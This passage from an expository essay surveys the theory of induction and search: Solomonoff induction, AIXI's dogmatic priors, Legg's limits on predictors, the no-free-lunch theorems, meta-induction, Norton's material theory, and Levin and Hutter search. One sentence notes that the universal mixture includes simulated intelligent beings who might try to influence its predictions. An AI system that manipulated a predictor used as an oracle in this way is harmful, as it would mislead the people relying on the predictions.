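Predictions, however, depend on the ratio M(x1) / M(x), and an estimate of a ratio can rise or fall. Suppose that after a day the estimates are 0.008 for M(x1) and 0.010 for M(x), so the predicted probability of a 1 is 80 per cent. The next day, some slow programs print x followed by a 0, which adds 0.006 to the estimate of M(x) alone, and the prediction falls to 50 per cent. Later, others print x followed by a 1, which adds 0.016 to both estimates, and the prediction rises to 75 per cent. No one knows at any point what the programs still running will do.

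Leike and Hutter proved that no cleverer technique avoids this, and Sterkenburg has a shorter proof. Suppose a program could approximate the predictions from below, with estimates that only rise. We can use it to build a sequence that starts with a run of 1s. An endless run of 1s is computable, so after enough of them the predicted probability of another must exceed 1/2. The program will eventually confirm this, because its estimate will rise above 1/2 and can't fall back. We then add a 0, followed by more 1s until the program confirms that the probability of a 1 is above 1/2 again, then another 0, and so on for ever. A computer can generate this sequence, so the predictions should converge on it. But they give a 1 a probability above 1/2 just before each of infinitely many 0s, which is a contradiction.

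The predictions are therefore computable only in the limit. Some program produces a series of guesses that converges to the right value, but it doesn't show how close each guess is. Leike and Hutter liken this to an *anytime algorithm*, which its user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer.

But, as Sterkenburg notes, anyone who wants a prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, that program and the approximation together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. If no program could make the decision, the user has no way to follow the method. Widening the class to include every predictor that is computable in the limit doesn't help, because a version of Putnam's argument works at that level and at every level above it.

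Solomonoff induction can make good predictions even about some sequences that no program can generate. One example is the list that records, for each program in turn, whether it ever finishes. The convergence theorem does not cover this list, because no program can generate it. But anyone who knew how many of the first million programs finish could run them all side by side until that many had finished, and conclude that the rest never will. That number takes only 20 bits to write down, so a short program can print the first million entries, and M's total loss on them is at most 20 bits plus the length of the instructions. Someone with access to M who learned each answer after predicting it would get nearly all of them right. Only an imaginary computer that can complete infinitely many steps could supply these predictions, so Solomonoff induction is a standard of correctness, but nobody can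 follow it as a procedure.

### The choice of machine

Even as a standard, Solomonoff induction does not give a unique answer, because the length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. Supporters usually reply with the *invariance theorem*. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first reading a fixed-length program called an interpreter. If the interpreter takes 1,000 bits, switching machines can increase the total loss on any sequence by at most 1,000 bits, which is negligible if the sequence is long enough.

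However, the interpreter can be as long as you like. Sterkenburg explains that if someone picks two machines and then collects more and more data, the difference per bit shrinks towards zero, but if the data come first, someone can pick two machines that differ by any amount on those data. Scientists are always in the situation where the data come first, since they have a finite amount of data and have to decide what to expect next.

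Suppose a machine prints a thousand 1s followed by endless 0s whenever the first bit of its program is 0, and otherwise works normally. That hypothesis gets a weight of 1/2. If "print 1 for ever" takes 20 bits on this machine, then after a thousand 1s the odds between the two hypotheses are about 500,000 to 1 in favour of a 0 coming next. If another 1 comes up instead, the method loses about 19 bits at once and then predicts sensibly again. This loss is within the bound on log loss, but the bound doesn't help anyone who needed a good prediction at that moment. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out more generally that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the sequence observed so far, the limit on the number of errors guarantees nothing.

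The same paper shows that things are much worse for AIXI, Hutter's imaginary agent that chooses actions as well as predicting. AIXI uses a mixture like Solomonoff's over all the environments it might be in, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. This can go wrong because, for any computable rule of behaviour, such as "always turn left", a prior can put nearly all its weight on one environment that penalises breaking the rule. That environment behaves exactly as an ordinary mixture would predict while the agent obeys the rule, but gives no reward once the agent has broken it.

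AIXI will obey the rule as long as it expects more than some tiny reward for doing so. While it obeys, its observations are equally likely whether or not the threat is real, so the threat never becomes less probable. Leike and Hutter call this a *dogmatic prior*, and show that for any computable rule of behaviour, some prior of this kind makes AIXI get almost exactly the reward that following the rule would get. A predictor with a bad prior will recover because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. Making the agent explore more than is optimal under its prior can help prevent this failure.

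None of this would matter much if there were a natural choice of universal machine, but Leike and Hutter report that attempts to identify one have left no answer in sight. Even with a sensible machine, the mixture includes programs that simulate intelligent beings who might want to influence the predictions, which is a concern for anyone who would use it as an oracle.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics object that Solomonoff induction depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that it is not computable. Supporters' standard replies are that the effects of this choice fade in the long run and that computable approximations exist. Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that nobody can give both replies at once.

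The choice of machine matters less as data accumulate because every universal mixture gives some weight to every computable predictor. By Putnam's argument, no computable approximation can do this. Suppose two people start from different machines, and each runs only programs that finish within some time limit. If the data come from a program too slow for both limits, neither person has the right hypothesis, and their predictions may differ forever.

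Neth concludes that unless someone finds a principled way to choose the machine, either the method's predictions are subjective or it is useless as a guide to scientific inference. The argument seems sound, but a supporter could accept it, give up the second reply, and treat Solomonoff induction only as an ideal for judging other methods.

### The gold standard

Solomonoff took roughly this view, writing in 1997 that his theory could serve as "a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this to Jennifer Carr's defence of ideal norms in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, which holds that a norm can apply to people who cannot meet it. The usual way to approximate the ideal is to limit the length of programs and the number of steps each may take, then raise these limits as computers improve. As the limits grow without bound, the approximation converges to M.

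Sterkenburg objects that "approximating M" means very little until someone has chosen a machine. For any computable predictor, even one that always expects a 0, there is a universal machine for which this predictor counts as an approximation, because it is the only one the machine runs within the limits. The advice to approximate M therefore rules out no computable predictor. The theory also gives no reason to choose one universal machine over another, because its argument for M is that M converges on every computable pattern, and this is true for all of them.

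His more serious objection is that no computable approximation converges on every computable pattern, so none has the property that made M attractive. He thinks little remains beyond advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he questions whether that advice needed so much mathematics.

The proofs of convergence and of the bound on log loss only require every predictor to have some weight. They would still hold if a few long programs had more weight than many short ones, so they don't justify giving simpler hypotheses more weight, as a supporter might want to. Sterkenburg also notes that any set of probabilities amounts to a preference for simplicity under some way of measuring length. He recommends accepting that every usable method has an inductive bias and thinking hard about which bias suits the problem.

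These objections seem to defeat the claim that approximations inherit M's universal guarantee. Computable mixtures still have a weaker guarantee, because the bound of −log₂ w(i) holds for any collection of predictors. Someone who mixes a thousand forecasting programs with equal weights will lose at most 10 bits more than the best of them. She has no guarantee relative to predictors she left out. Shane Legg also proved that any program that can learn enough of the possible patterns must itself be complicated.

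Solomonoff induction is also harder to use as a standard than the Carnot limit, to which Yudkowsky compared Bayes' theorem. An engineer can calculate the Carnot limit from two temperatures, but nobody can calculate M's total loss on a set of data. Running more programs for longer can only raise the estimate of M(x), which lowers the estimate of the loss. A researcher could therefore discover that her predictor is at least 50,000 bits worse than the ideal, but never that it is at most 50,000 bits worse.

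### Two new versions

Two papers from 2026 try to give universal induction a better foundation. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that no measure of simplicity is absolute, and list Sterkenburg and Neth among the critics of the gold-standard view. They give the machine everything the learner already has access to, such as stored files and the contents of the web, rather than looking for a natural machine. They call this the learner's *information vantage point* and model it as an extra tape that programs can read. Computer scientists call such a tape an oracle, but it is only a source of data, not a question-answering AI system. The length of the program needed to produce something then depends on what the learner can access. For example, a learner with web access can produce the full text of *Hamlet* with a short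 program that downloads it.

Their main theorem limits how far any rival can beat this method. Let q be what the learner has access to, p the rival's code and x the data. Up to a constant that depends only on the reference machine,

loss of the method on x − loss of the rival on x ≤ the information about x that is in p but not in q.

They measure that information by how much the mixture's probability for x would rise if it had access to p as well as q. If access to p would make x 1,024 times as probable, p contains 10 bits of information about x. A rival with next year's football results in its code could therefore easily win at predicting them. But if a rival's code were enormous and had nothing to do with the data, it could gain almost nothing, whereas the older bound allowed it an advantage as large as the code's length.

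Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that programs cannot create this kind of information from nothing. A 50-bit program, even with unlimited coin tosses, can produce codes that contain on average at most about 50 bits of information about the data beyond what q already contains. They conclude that their method may predict badly, but that no realistic alternative will do much better.

This improves on the invariance theorem by showing what the remaining difference between predictors consists of. It partly answers the objection about the choice of machine, because a learner who has a better programming language can include it in q. But the theorem takes q as given and, by assuming unlimited time and memory, again assumes logical omniscience. A learner who knew only what people knew in 1960 would count as having every method mathematicians have worked out since, because it could find them by searching.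 Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation "perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer", the design behind most current language models. They say their method is not computable, and they leave aside the trade-off between computing time and data, so Sterkenburg's objection to approximations still stands.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) addresses a different problem. Solomonoff's method predicts how one sequence will continue, but engineers train language models on large collections of separate documents. Joining the documents into one long sequence can introduce patterns unrelated to their contents, such as alphabetical order. Young's version spreads its weight over all universal machines, each of which has its own Solomonoff prior over documents. After each document, it multiplies every machine's weight by the probability that the machine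 assigned to that document, so in effect the choice of machine depends partly on the data.

The bound has the same form as before. If the true source of the documents has a starting weight of 2^-20, the method's total extra loss is less than 20 bits, or less than 0.00002 bits per document over a million documents. To apply this to real collections, Young assumes that the order of the documents doesn't matter and that a computer could in principle approximate the source's probabilities from below. He also relies on an extension of de Finetti's theorem, a result about data whose order doesn't matter. Nobody has yet proved that extension for this setting.

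Young's main theorem is that his method gives exactly the same family of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction. This shows that the hierarchy is a legitimate way to describe learning from a collection of documents. It also means that Putnam's argument applies equally to both versions, and that the arbitrary choice of a machine has become an arbitrary choice of starting weights for all the machines. Young acknowledges both limitations and accepts that any suggestions for practical learning drawn from his theory may be as impractical as Solomonoff's.

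## Can a powerful learning method be simple and free of assumptions?

Solomonoff's formula fits on one line, but nobody can run it, and the versions people can run lose its guarantee. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved that no equally short formula can both run on a real computer and learn every pattern up to a high level of complexity.

### Powerful predictors are complicated

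Shane Legg used a simpler kind of predictor than Solomonoff's. It guesses the next bit from the bits so far, and it always finishes. It *learns* a sequence if it makes no more mistakes after some point. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Both depend on the choice of universal machine, so Legg's results hold only up to a fixed number of bits.

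A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. The rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with 0s forever. But no simple predictor can learn every sequence up to a high complexity. This again follows from Putnam's construction. A program can print a sequence that a predictor gets wrong at every bit, using only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its guesses. Suppose those instructions take 100 bits. Then a predictor of 500 bits fails on some sequence of complexity 600 or less. So a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of more than n − 100.

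Legg also showed that such predictors exist and need be only slightly longer than n bits. Suppose a predictor is given h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. After seeing k bits of data, it runs all the programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then takes the first of these that matches the data and guesses the next bit that program printed. Early on, some of the h programs may be ones that will soon stop printing. Eventually only the programs that print forever can reach k + 1 bits, and the data eliminate the wrong ones among them.

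For n = 1,000, a predictor needs about 1,021 bits to store h, plus a fixed number for its instructions. No program can calculate h for every n. If one could, that program and the number n would be enough to build the predictor, which would be far simpler than Legg's theorem allows.

### No proof that they work

Someone who found one of these predictors by luck could not prove that it was one if n were large enough. For any formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that proves nothing false, Legg imagines a program that searches all the system's proofs for one that shows that some predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If the program finds such a proof, it prints the predictor and stops.

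This search program is short. It contains a description of the axioms, some instructions and the number n, which takes only 20 bits to write down even when n is a million. Any predictor it printed would have low complexity, because a short program had produced it. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to a million must have a complexity of about a million. The search therefore never succeeds, which means the system contains no such proof. Gregory Chaitin had used a similar argument to prove Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no reasonable set of axioms settles every question of arithmetic.

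Legg estimates that for reasonable choices of axioms and machine, no such proofs exist beyond an n on the order of 1,000. That many bits encode about 125 characters of ordinary text, so the limit is low. Better axioms would raise it, but only by roughly the number of bits needed to write them down.

He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". He applies this also to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring a reward. Researchers would then be finding their best methods by trial, with no proof that they work, which is close to what quila feared.

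### What this leaves for ordinary questions

Another result in the same paper greatly weakens this conclusion. One short predictor learns every sequence that some program can print at a modest pace, reaching the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps for every n beyond some point. The predictor uses search-and-check over programs. After n bits of data, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. It discards those that disagree with the data or have not yet printed the next bit, then predicts the next bit printed by the first program left.

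This pace is extremely slow. By the hundredth bit, 2^n steps would take a computer forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. The argument also works with 2^(2^n) steps, so the sequences that require a complicated predictor take too long for anyone ever to compute in practice. If the weather or the price of copper follows any rule that a person could use, the short predictor will eventually learn it.

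For ordinary questions, then, Legg's theorem gives no reason to think that a method that eventually works must be complicated. We can argue in advance that the short predictor will succeed, but it is too slow to be feasible. After n bits of data, it has to try about 2^(n+1) programs for 2^(n+1) steps each. At a billion steps a second, a guess takes 73 minutes after 20 bits and 146 years after 30. The predictor also can't detect a pattern whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long until it has seen 1,000 bits.

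A version of the theorem does apply to feasible methods. Legg notes that his proof still works if complexity includes running time as well as length, because reversing a guess adds almost nothing to either. A predictor that learns everything up to a certain complexity must therefore be about that complex itself, whether it is long, slow or both. The short predictor meets this requirement by being slow, and a quick one would have to be long.

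This still concerns methods that have to learn *every* sequence up to some limit. The sequence that defeats a predictor is built from the predictor's own code. An opponent with a copy of the program might produce it, but there is no reason to expect it in rainfall records. A designer who accepts failure on some sequences can have a short, quick method that is provably right on the rest, but she then has to assume that the rest include the sequences she cares about.

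### No free lunch

In the 1990s David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which seem to show that no such assumption is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a bowl of oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone uses the previous mornings to predict whether the oatmeal will be tasty (1) or not (0). There are eight possible histories. A method has to specify one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each possible outcome of the first) and four for the third. That is seven guesses, each 0 or 1, so there are 2^7, or 128, possible methods.

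Here are two of them. Both predict "tasty" on the first morning. After that, one always predicts the same as the day before and the other always predicts the opposite.

| History | Mistakes by "same as yesterday" | Mistakes by "opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0 | 2 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 |
| 010 | 3 | 1 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 |
| 000 | 1 | 3 |

Each method gets one history completely right and one completely wrong, and makes one mistake on three histories and two on the other three. The same is true of the other 126 methods. Whatever has happened so far, half of the remaining histories continue with a 1 and half with a 0, so every guess is right in exactly half of them.

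The average gives every history the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the oatmeal depends on coin tosses. Nobody can learn to predict coin tosses, so all the methods tie. Carnap ran into the same problem in building his logic of induction. As the philosopher John Norton recounts in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (2011), Carnap began by giving every complete description of the world an equal probability. He found that seeing two things with some property then did not change the probability that a third would have it, so he changed the weights.

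Unequal weights break the tie. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses a method's performance as an inner product, which means multiplying its score in each possible world by that world's weight and adding the results. Suppose 111 and 000 each have a probability of 1/4 and the other six histories 1/12 each. "Same as yesterday" then makes 1⅙ mistakes on average, and "opposite of yesterday" makes 1⅚. If 101 and 010 have the 1/4 probabilities instead, the two averages swap.

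Wolpert knew this, and replied that as many weightings favour one method as favour the other, so anyone who prefers a method needs to argue that the real world has a suitable weighting. He applied this even to *cross-validation*, which means training several methods on part of the data and choosing the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. He denied that this has any more formal justification than choosing the one that makes the most mistakes.

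### Two ways to read the theorems

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden is on Wolpert to justify the equal weights, and they see little reason to believe that the universe has any distribution over learning problems at all. They still accept a weaker claim, which doesn't depend on an average. For any rule that goes straight from data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another rule does well. Putnam's argument is one example. Every such rule therefore has an *inductive bias*, a set of assumptions that lead it to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well.

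They point out, however, that many standard methods are not rules of this kind, because they require a set of assumptions as a separate input. In *empirical risk minimisation*, for example, the user supplies a list of candidate rules along with the data, and the method picks the rule with the fewest mistakes on the data. If the examples are independent draws from a single source, the expected error rate of the chosen rule on new cases exceeds that of the best rule on the list by at most

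√(ln N / 2n),

where N is the number of rules and n the number of examples. With a million rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 2.6 percentage points. Picking the rule with the *most* mistakes has a matching guarantee that it will end up close to the worst rule on the list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it absurd to call the two methods equally justified. In a world of coin tosses both guarantees would still hold, but the best rule and the worst would each be wrong about half the time.

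This seems the right way to reconcile the theorems with the success of machine learning. A method can be completely general and have a proof behind it, as long as someone else supplies the list. As they admit, this only moves the difficulty to the choice of list, because the user needs a reason to think that the list contains a good rule, and that reason will usually rest on earlier inductions. They add that the method and the list are hard to separate in deep learning.

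Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, are more optimistic and argue that one assumption suits most real problems. They start from the fact that nearly all strings are incompressible. At most one string in 512 can be produced by a program at least 10 bits shorter than itself. Averaging over all possible datasets therefore means averaging over data with almost no patterns. They prove that a classifier's size limits how far it can beat guessing on random labels. A classifier that predicted the labels well would compress them, since you could store the classifier and a short list of corrections instead of the labels.

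Labels in real data can be compressed far more than random labels. Goldblum and colleagues showed this by using trained networks to compress the labels of many tables of data and two standard collections of images. They also arranged tables of data, on matters such as airline delays, as images and found that networks designed for images could learn from them. They conclude that a single flexible method with a preference for simplicity can handle a wide range of problems, and that people need to tailor methods to problems much less than the no-free-lunch theorems suggest.

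This is good evidence against the view that the world is like a series of coin tosses, with two qualifications. First, people tend to collect and share datasets because they expect to find something in them, so these may be more orderly than a fair sample of questions would be. Second, a short program may exist without anybody being able to find it. For example, a short program can use a modern cipher with a 256-bit key to generate a million bits, yet nobody knows a feasible way to predict the next bit better than chance without the key. A preference for simplicity doesn't help there unless the learner also has an impractical amount of time.

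The argument is also an induction, because it infers from the simple patterns in past datasets that the next one will probably have them too. David Hume objected in the eighteenth century that logic alone can't show that patterns will continue, since supposing that they stop involves no contradiction. Past experience can't show it either, because using the past to predict the future already assumes that patterns continue.

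### Copying whoever is ahead

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz concedes Hume's point. According to UC Irvine's abstract of his talk *The Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2024), he argues that one kind of induction is optimal, meaning that no available method does better in the long run. He doesn't try to show that induction is reliable.

The method is *meta-induction*, which applies induction to the track records of other methods. In Schurz's preferred version, each method's weight depends on how far it has outscored the meta-inductivist so far. Suppose she has 60 points after 100 days, and three weather forecasters have 70, 65 and 50. The first two are ahead of her by 10 and 5 points, so she gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The third is behind her and gets a weight of 0. If the first now puts the chance of rain at 90 per cent and the second at 30 per cent, she puts it at 70 per cent. The forecasters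 can use any method, so if one claims to be clairvoyant and keeps being right, she will end up copying him.

Like the bound on log loss for mixtures, the guarantee holds for every sequence of events, so it requires no assumption about whether nature is orderly. With a fixed set of forecasters, the average amount by which she trails the best of them shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because, over a long period, any given method scores close to half on almost all possible sequences. She has nothing to gain or lose by copying others on those sequences, but she benefits on the rare ones where some method does much better.

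But the guarantee covers meta-induction, and Hume was asking about ordinary induction. Schurz connects the two by arguing that scientific induction has the best record so far, so a meta-inductivist should currently use it. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing levels: meta-induction and the problem of induction*, examines this step and finds no convincing argument for it. The problem seems to be that the theorem is about someone who keeps comparing records forever and is ready to switch methods. It guarantees nothing about the next prediction, or about someone who adopts the current best method and stops checking.

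The set of forecasters also changes in practice, because people invent new methods. Sterkenburg argues in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* that Schurz needs a notion of optimality that can handle a growing set. More recently, Schurz (2024) turned from predictions to general laws in *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*.

Meta-induction comes closer to being free of assumptions than most candidates for the ideal procedure. But it works only for questions that come in a long series, with the right answers revealed along the way. It also can't do much better than the forecasters it draws on, so the good ideas still have to come from them.

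### Norton's local facts

Norton thinks that philosophers have failed to find a universal rule of induction because there isn't one. His main example in *A Material Theory of Induction* (Norton 2003) is a pair of inferences with the same form. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, a chemist may conclude that all bismuth does, but if some samples of wax melt at 91°C, she may not conclude that all wax does. This is because samples of an element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons. Norton believes that every good induction depends on some fact of this kind, which holds only in a particular field.

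He argues that no rule can both be universal and work. Limiting the rule "some As are Bs, so all As are Bs" to uniform As does not rescue it, because nothing is uniform in every respect, and the only general way to say which respects matter is to say that they are the ones for which the rule works. More definite principles are no longer universal. For example, one of Bertrand Russell's principles of induction ruled out action at a distance. If his principles covered all induction, nobody could learn by induction in a universe where distant objects affect each other directly.

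Norton also claims that his theory escapes Hume's problem, since there is no universal rule left to justify. Kelly (2010) makes the main objection in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*. The fact about elements can't justify the chemist's inference merely by being true. If it could, a defender of a universal rule could equally say that the world happens to suit the rule. The chemist has to know the fact, which is itself a generalisation that chemists learned by induction. That induction needed some earlier fact, and so on. But just before anyone had learned anything by induction, people had only their observations and what followed logically from them, which don't seem to include any fact that could justify the first step.

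In a later paper, Norton replied that critics who raise this regress assume an "unsustainable, hierarchical empiricism", in which each belief may rest only on beliefs closer to observation. He thinks scientific beliefs support each other in many directions, so there was never a first induction of the kind Kelly describes. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, doubts that this avoids Kelly's problem, and argues that Norton's theory fails to answer Hume regardless of whether the facts or knowledge of them justifies an induction.

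Norton's account seems accurate for working scientists, who already have plenty of facts. It is less helpful for a procedure meant to answer every question, which would have to start without any facts. If he is right, there is no ideal procedure for questions about the world in general, though there may be good ones for particular fields.

Even so, this would not mean that people can find answers only by trial. Before she melts anything, the chemist can explain why a few samples of bismuth will be enough and why a few samples of wax will not. Her reasons are good even though they would be useless to an economist.

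## Are there tasks that only search can solve?

quila feared that some tasks might have no solution except through training or another kind of search. The theory of computation has most to offer on this when answers are easy to check. Anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, or a timetable by looking for clashes, even if it took someone months to find. A single method solves every solvable problem of this kind almost as fast as the best possible program, in a very generous sense of "almost". That method is itself a search.

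### Running every program at once

Levin stated the result in one sentence, without a proof, in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973). His method, now called *universal search* or *Levin search*, runs all possible programs at the same time and tests whatever they print. A program of l bits gets 2^(−l) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. The search stops at the first output that passes the test. If some program of l bits finds a solution in t steps, including the time to check it, universal search finds one within 2^l × t steps.

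A simple version puts the programs in a numbered list. It gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Suppose the tenth program can find a factor of some large number in 500 steps. That program gets one step in every 1,024, so the search finds a factor after about 512,000 steps. Nobody needs to know that the tenth program is good, or prove anything about it, because the test rejects wrong outputs.

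So an ideal procedure exists for problems with checkable answers, if constant factors don't matter. Its one limitation is that it runs forever if the problem has no solution.

The constant factors matter a great deal in practice. If a 20-bit program solves a problem in one second, universal search may need 12 days. For a 40-bit program it may need 35,000 years, and for a 100-bit program, where the factor is 2^100, or about 10^30, it may need 4 × 10^22 years. Most useful programs are far longer than 100 bits, which is about twelve characters of text.

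Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, showed that a better design could limit the slowdown to a fixed power of the program's length only if P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most experts think P is smaller than NP.

His proof takes a few lines. For any solvable puzzle of the kind with switches and conditions, there is a program with the solution written into it. This program is hardly longer than the puzzle and prints the answer at once. A universal search that was only mildly slower than this program would also solve the puzzle quickly. Since this holds for every solvable puzzle of this kind, and these puzzles are NP-hard, P would equal NP.

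Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove deep theorems, so they must have some fairly efficient and general way of guessing. Every wasted bit in a program doubles the search time, so a good universal search needs a language that wastes almost none. Levin suspects that brains have one, though he admits this is just a feeling. He also leaves open a precise question about colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Can every algorithm for this task be made to run ten times as fast on some infinite set of networks?

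Mathematicians also start with a large stock of earlier results, which shortens the description of whatever they are looking for. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) calculates that a model that can describe a solution in d fewer bits finds it 2^d times as fast. If experience with similar problems shortens the description of a solution from 100 bits to 40, the search becomes 2^60, or about a billion billion, times as fast. On this account, training improves the order in which the search tries candidates. Without training, the search would still reach the solution, but not in any useful amount of time.

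### Searching for proofs

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to replace Levin's huge factor with 5. His algorithm also works on problems whose answers are not easy to check. The user supplies an exact specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it, and the algorithm then does three jobs at once:

- It spends 10 per cent of its time listing all the proofs in some formal system. It keeps those that show that a particular program meets the specification and never takes more than a stated number of steps.
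- It spends another 10 per cent calculating these time limits for the input at hand, to see which of the programs it has found should finish first.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running whichever program currently looks fastest, and starts again with twice as many steps each time it runs out.

Let p be any program that provably meets the specification, and t(x) a provable limit on its running time for input x. Then

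time of Hutter's algorithm on x ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on x.

For example, the school method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about 2n³ steps, and Volker Strassen found a method that takes a multiple of n^2.81. When Hutter wrote, nobody knew whether any method needs only a multiple of n² log n. But if there is such a method and a proof that it works, Hutter's algorithm already takes at most about five times as long as that method on large enough tables.

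Nobody will ever have an input that is "large enough", because the constant c includes the time needed to find the right proof, which roughly doubles with each extra bit in the proof. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, c is more than 10^300 steps. Mathematicians can ignore c when they compare growth rates because it doesn't grow with the input. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous". Trevisan points out that if c grew only as a fixed power of the lengths of the program and its proof, P would again equal NP.

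The algorithm is also less useful outside mathematics and programming, because few everyday questions have an exact specification. Hutter says that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". And the user has to take the formal system on trust. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out that a proof within the system that Hutter's algorithm is correct would also prove that the system is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

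### Problems with no fastest program

No program can beat universal search by more than a constant factor on problems with quickly checkable answers. But Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that for some computable functions, every program has an alternative that is vastly faster on all but finitely many inputs, so no program is the fastest. One can even choose the size of the speedup. For example, one can construct a function such that for every program that computes it, another takes fewer than log₂ T steps on any input where the first takes T, with finitely many exceptions. An input that took the first program a quadrillion steps would then take the second fewer than 50.

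To compute the function's value for an input n, we go down a list of programs and run each on n for a limited time. We pick the first one that finishes in time and that the function has not yet contradicted, and give the function a different value from that program's output. Any program that is too fast will therefore be wrong on some input, so every correct program is slow. The programs near the top of the list have the longest time limits, so running them takes most of the time.

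But the function contradicts each program at most once. A faster method can therefore store a table of when this happened to each of the first thousand programs, and skip running them. A table for the first million makes it faster still. These faster programs exist, but there is no systematic way to find them, because no general method can work out the tables.

Hutter's algorithm doesn't conflict with this, because its speed guarantee covers only programs that have a proof of correctness. The theorem rules out an ideal procedure that is always the fastest, or even roughly the fastest, but a procedure can still be right, since Blum's functions are all computable. The functions in his proof are also artificial, and nobody would want their values for any other purpose.

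### Inverting a random function

Search is provably unavoidable for one kind of task. Suppose someone tosses a coin 40 times for every possible input and writes the results in an enormous table. The table is a *random function* with 40-bit outputs. A searcher wants any input that gives a particular output, such as forty 0s. Her only access to the table is to look up one input at a time.

Each new look-up has a chance of 2^-40, or about one in 1.1 trillion, of giving the output she wants. Earlier results don't change this, because each input had its own coin tosses. After q look-ups, her chance of success is therefore at most q / 2^40. A billion look-ups give her less than one chance in a thousand. She needs about 760 billion for an even chance, and 1.1 trillion on average. At a million look-ups a second, the average search takes nearly 13 days. With 80-bit outputs, it would take 38 billion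 years.

This proof covers every method that uses look-ups, known or unknown, even with unlimited computing time between them. Training a network on the first billion results wouldn't help, because there is no pattern to learn. Quantum computers can do better, because a single quantum look-up can involve many inputs at once. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm would need about 2^20 quantum look-ups, or roughly a million. But other researchers have proved that no quantum method can do substantially better, so even a quantum computer has to search.

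This is close to the situation quila had in mind, since coin flips alone determine which inputs work. Yet trying inputs in any order, without repeats, counts as an ideal procedure here, because we can prove that no other method on an ordinary computer needs fewer look-ups on average.

### Real functions and P versus NP

Nobody can toss coins for every possible input, so cryptographers use *hash functions*, which are short programs that scramble their input so thoroughly that the output looks random. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Its users assume that nobody can find an input that produces a given output much faster than by trying about 2^256 inputs. They could be wrong, because anyone can read the program, and a clever enough reader might find a shortcut that doesn't exist for a table of coin tosses.

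If P = NP, hash functions in general would have such shortcuts. Checking whether an input gives the right output is quick, so "Is there a 300-bit input that starts with 0 and gives this output?" is an NP question. With a quick way to answer questions like this, a searcher could work out the input one bit at a time, using about 300 questions instead of 2^256 tries. But "quick" here refers to how the time grows with the length of the input, so the method might still be too slow for SHA-256.

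Proving that P and NP differ would not be enough to show that hash functions are safe. It would show that every quick method fails on some cases, while cryptographers need every quick method to fail on nearly all cases. A function that is easy to compute but hard to invert in nearly all cases is called a *one-way function*. Levin constructed a particular function that is one-way if any function is. It treats parts of its input as programs and runs them, so it includes every other candidate. It has the same kind of slowdown as universal search. Trevisan notes that if the shortest program for a one-way function were 200 bits long, Levin's function would not be guaranteed to be hard to invert on inputs shorter than 2^200 bits.

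The proof for random functions doesn't carry over to real ones because it treats the function as a black box. Michael Dekhtiar showed in 1969 that some black boxes take exponential time to invert. Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay independently found the same result, but also found black boxes with which everything in NP becomes easy. A proof that search is unavoidable for a real function will have to use facts about its code.

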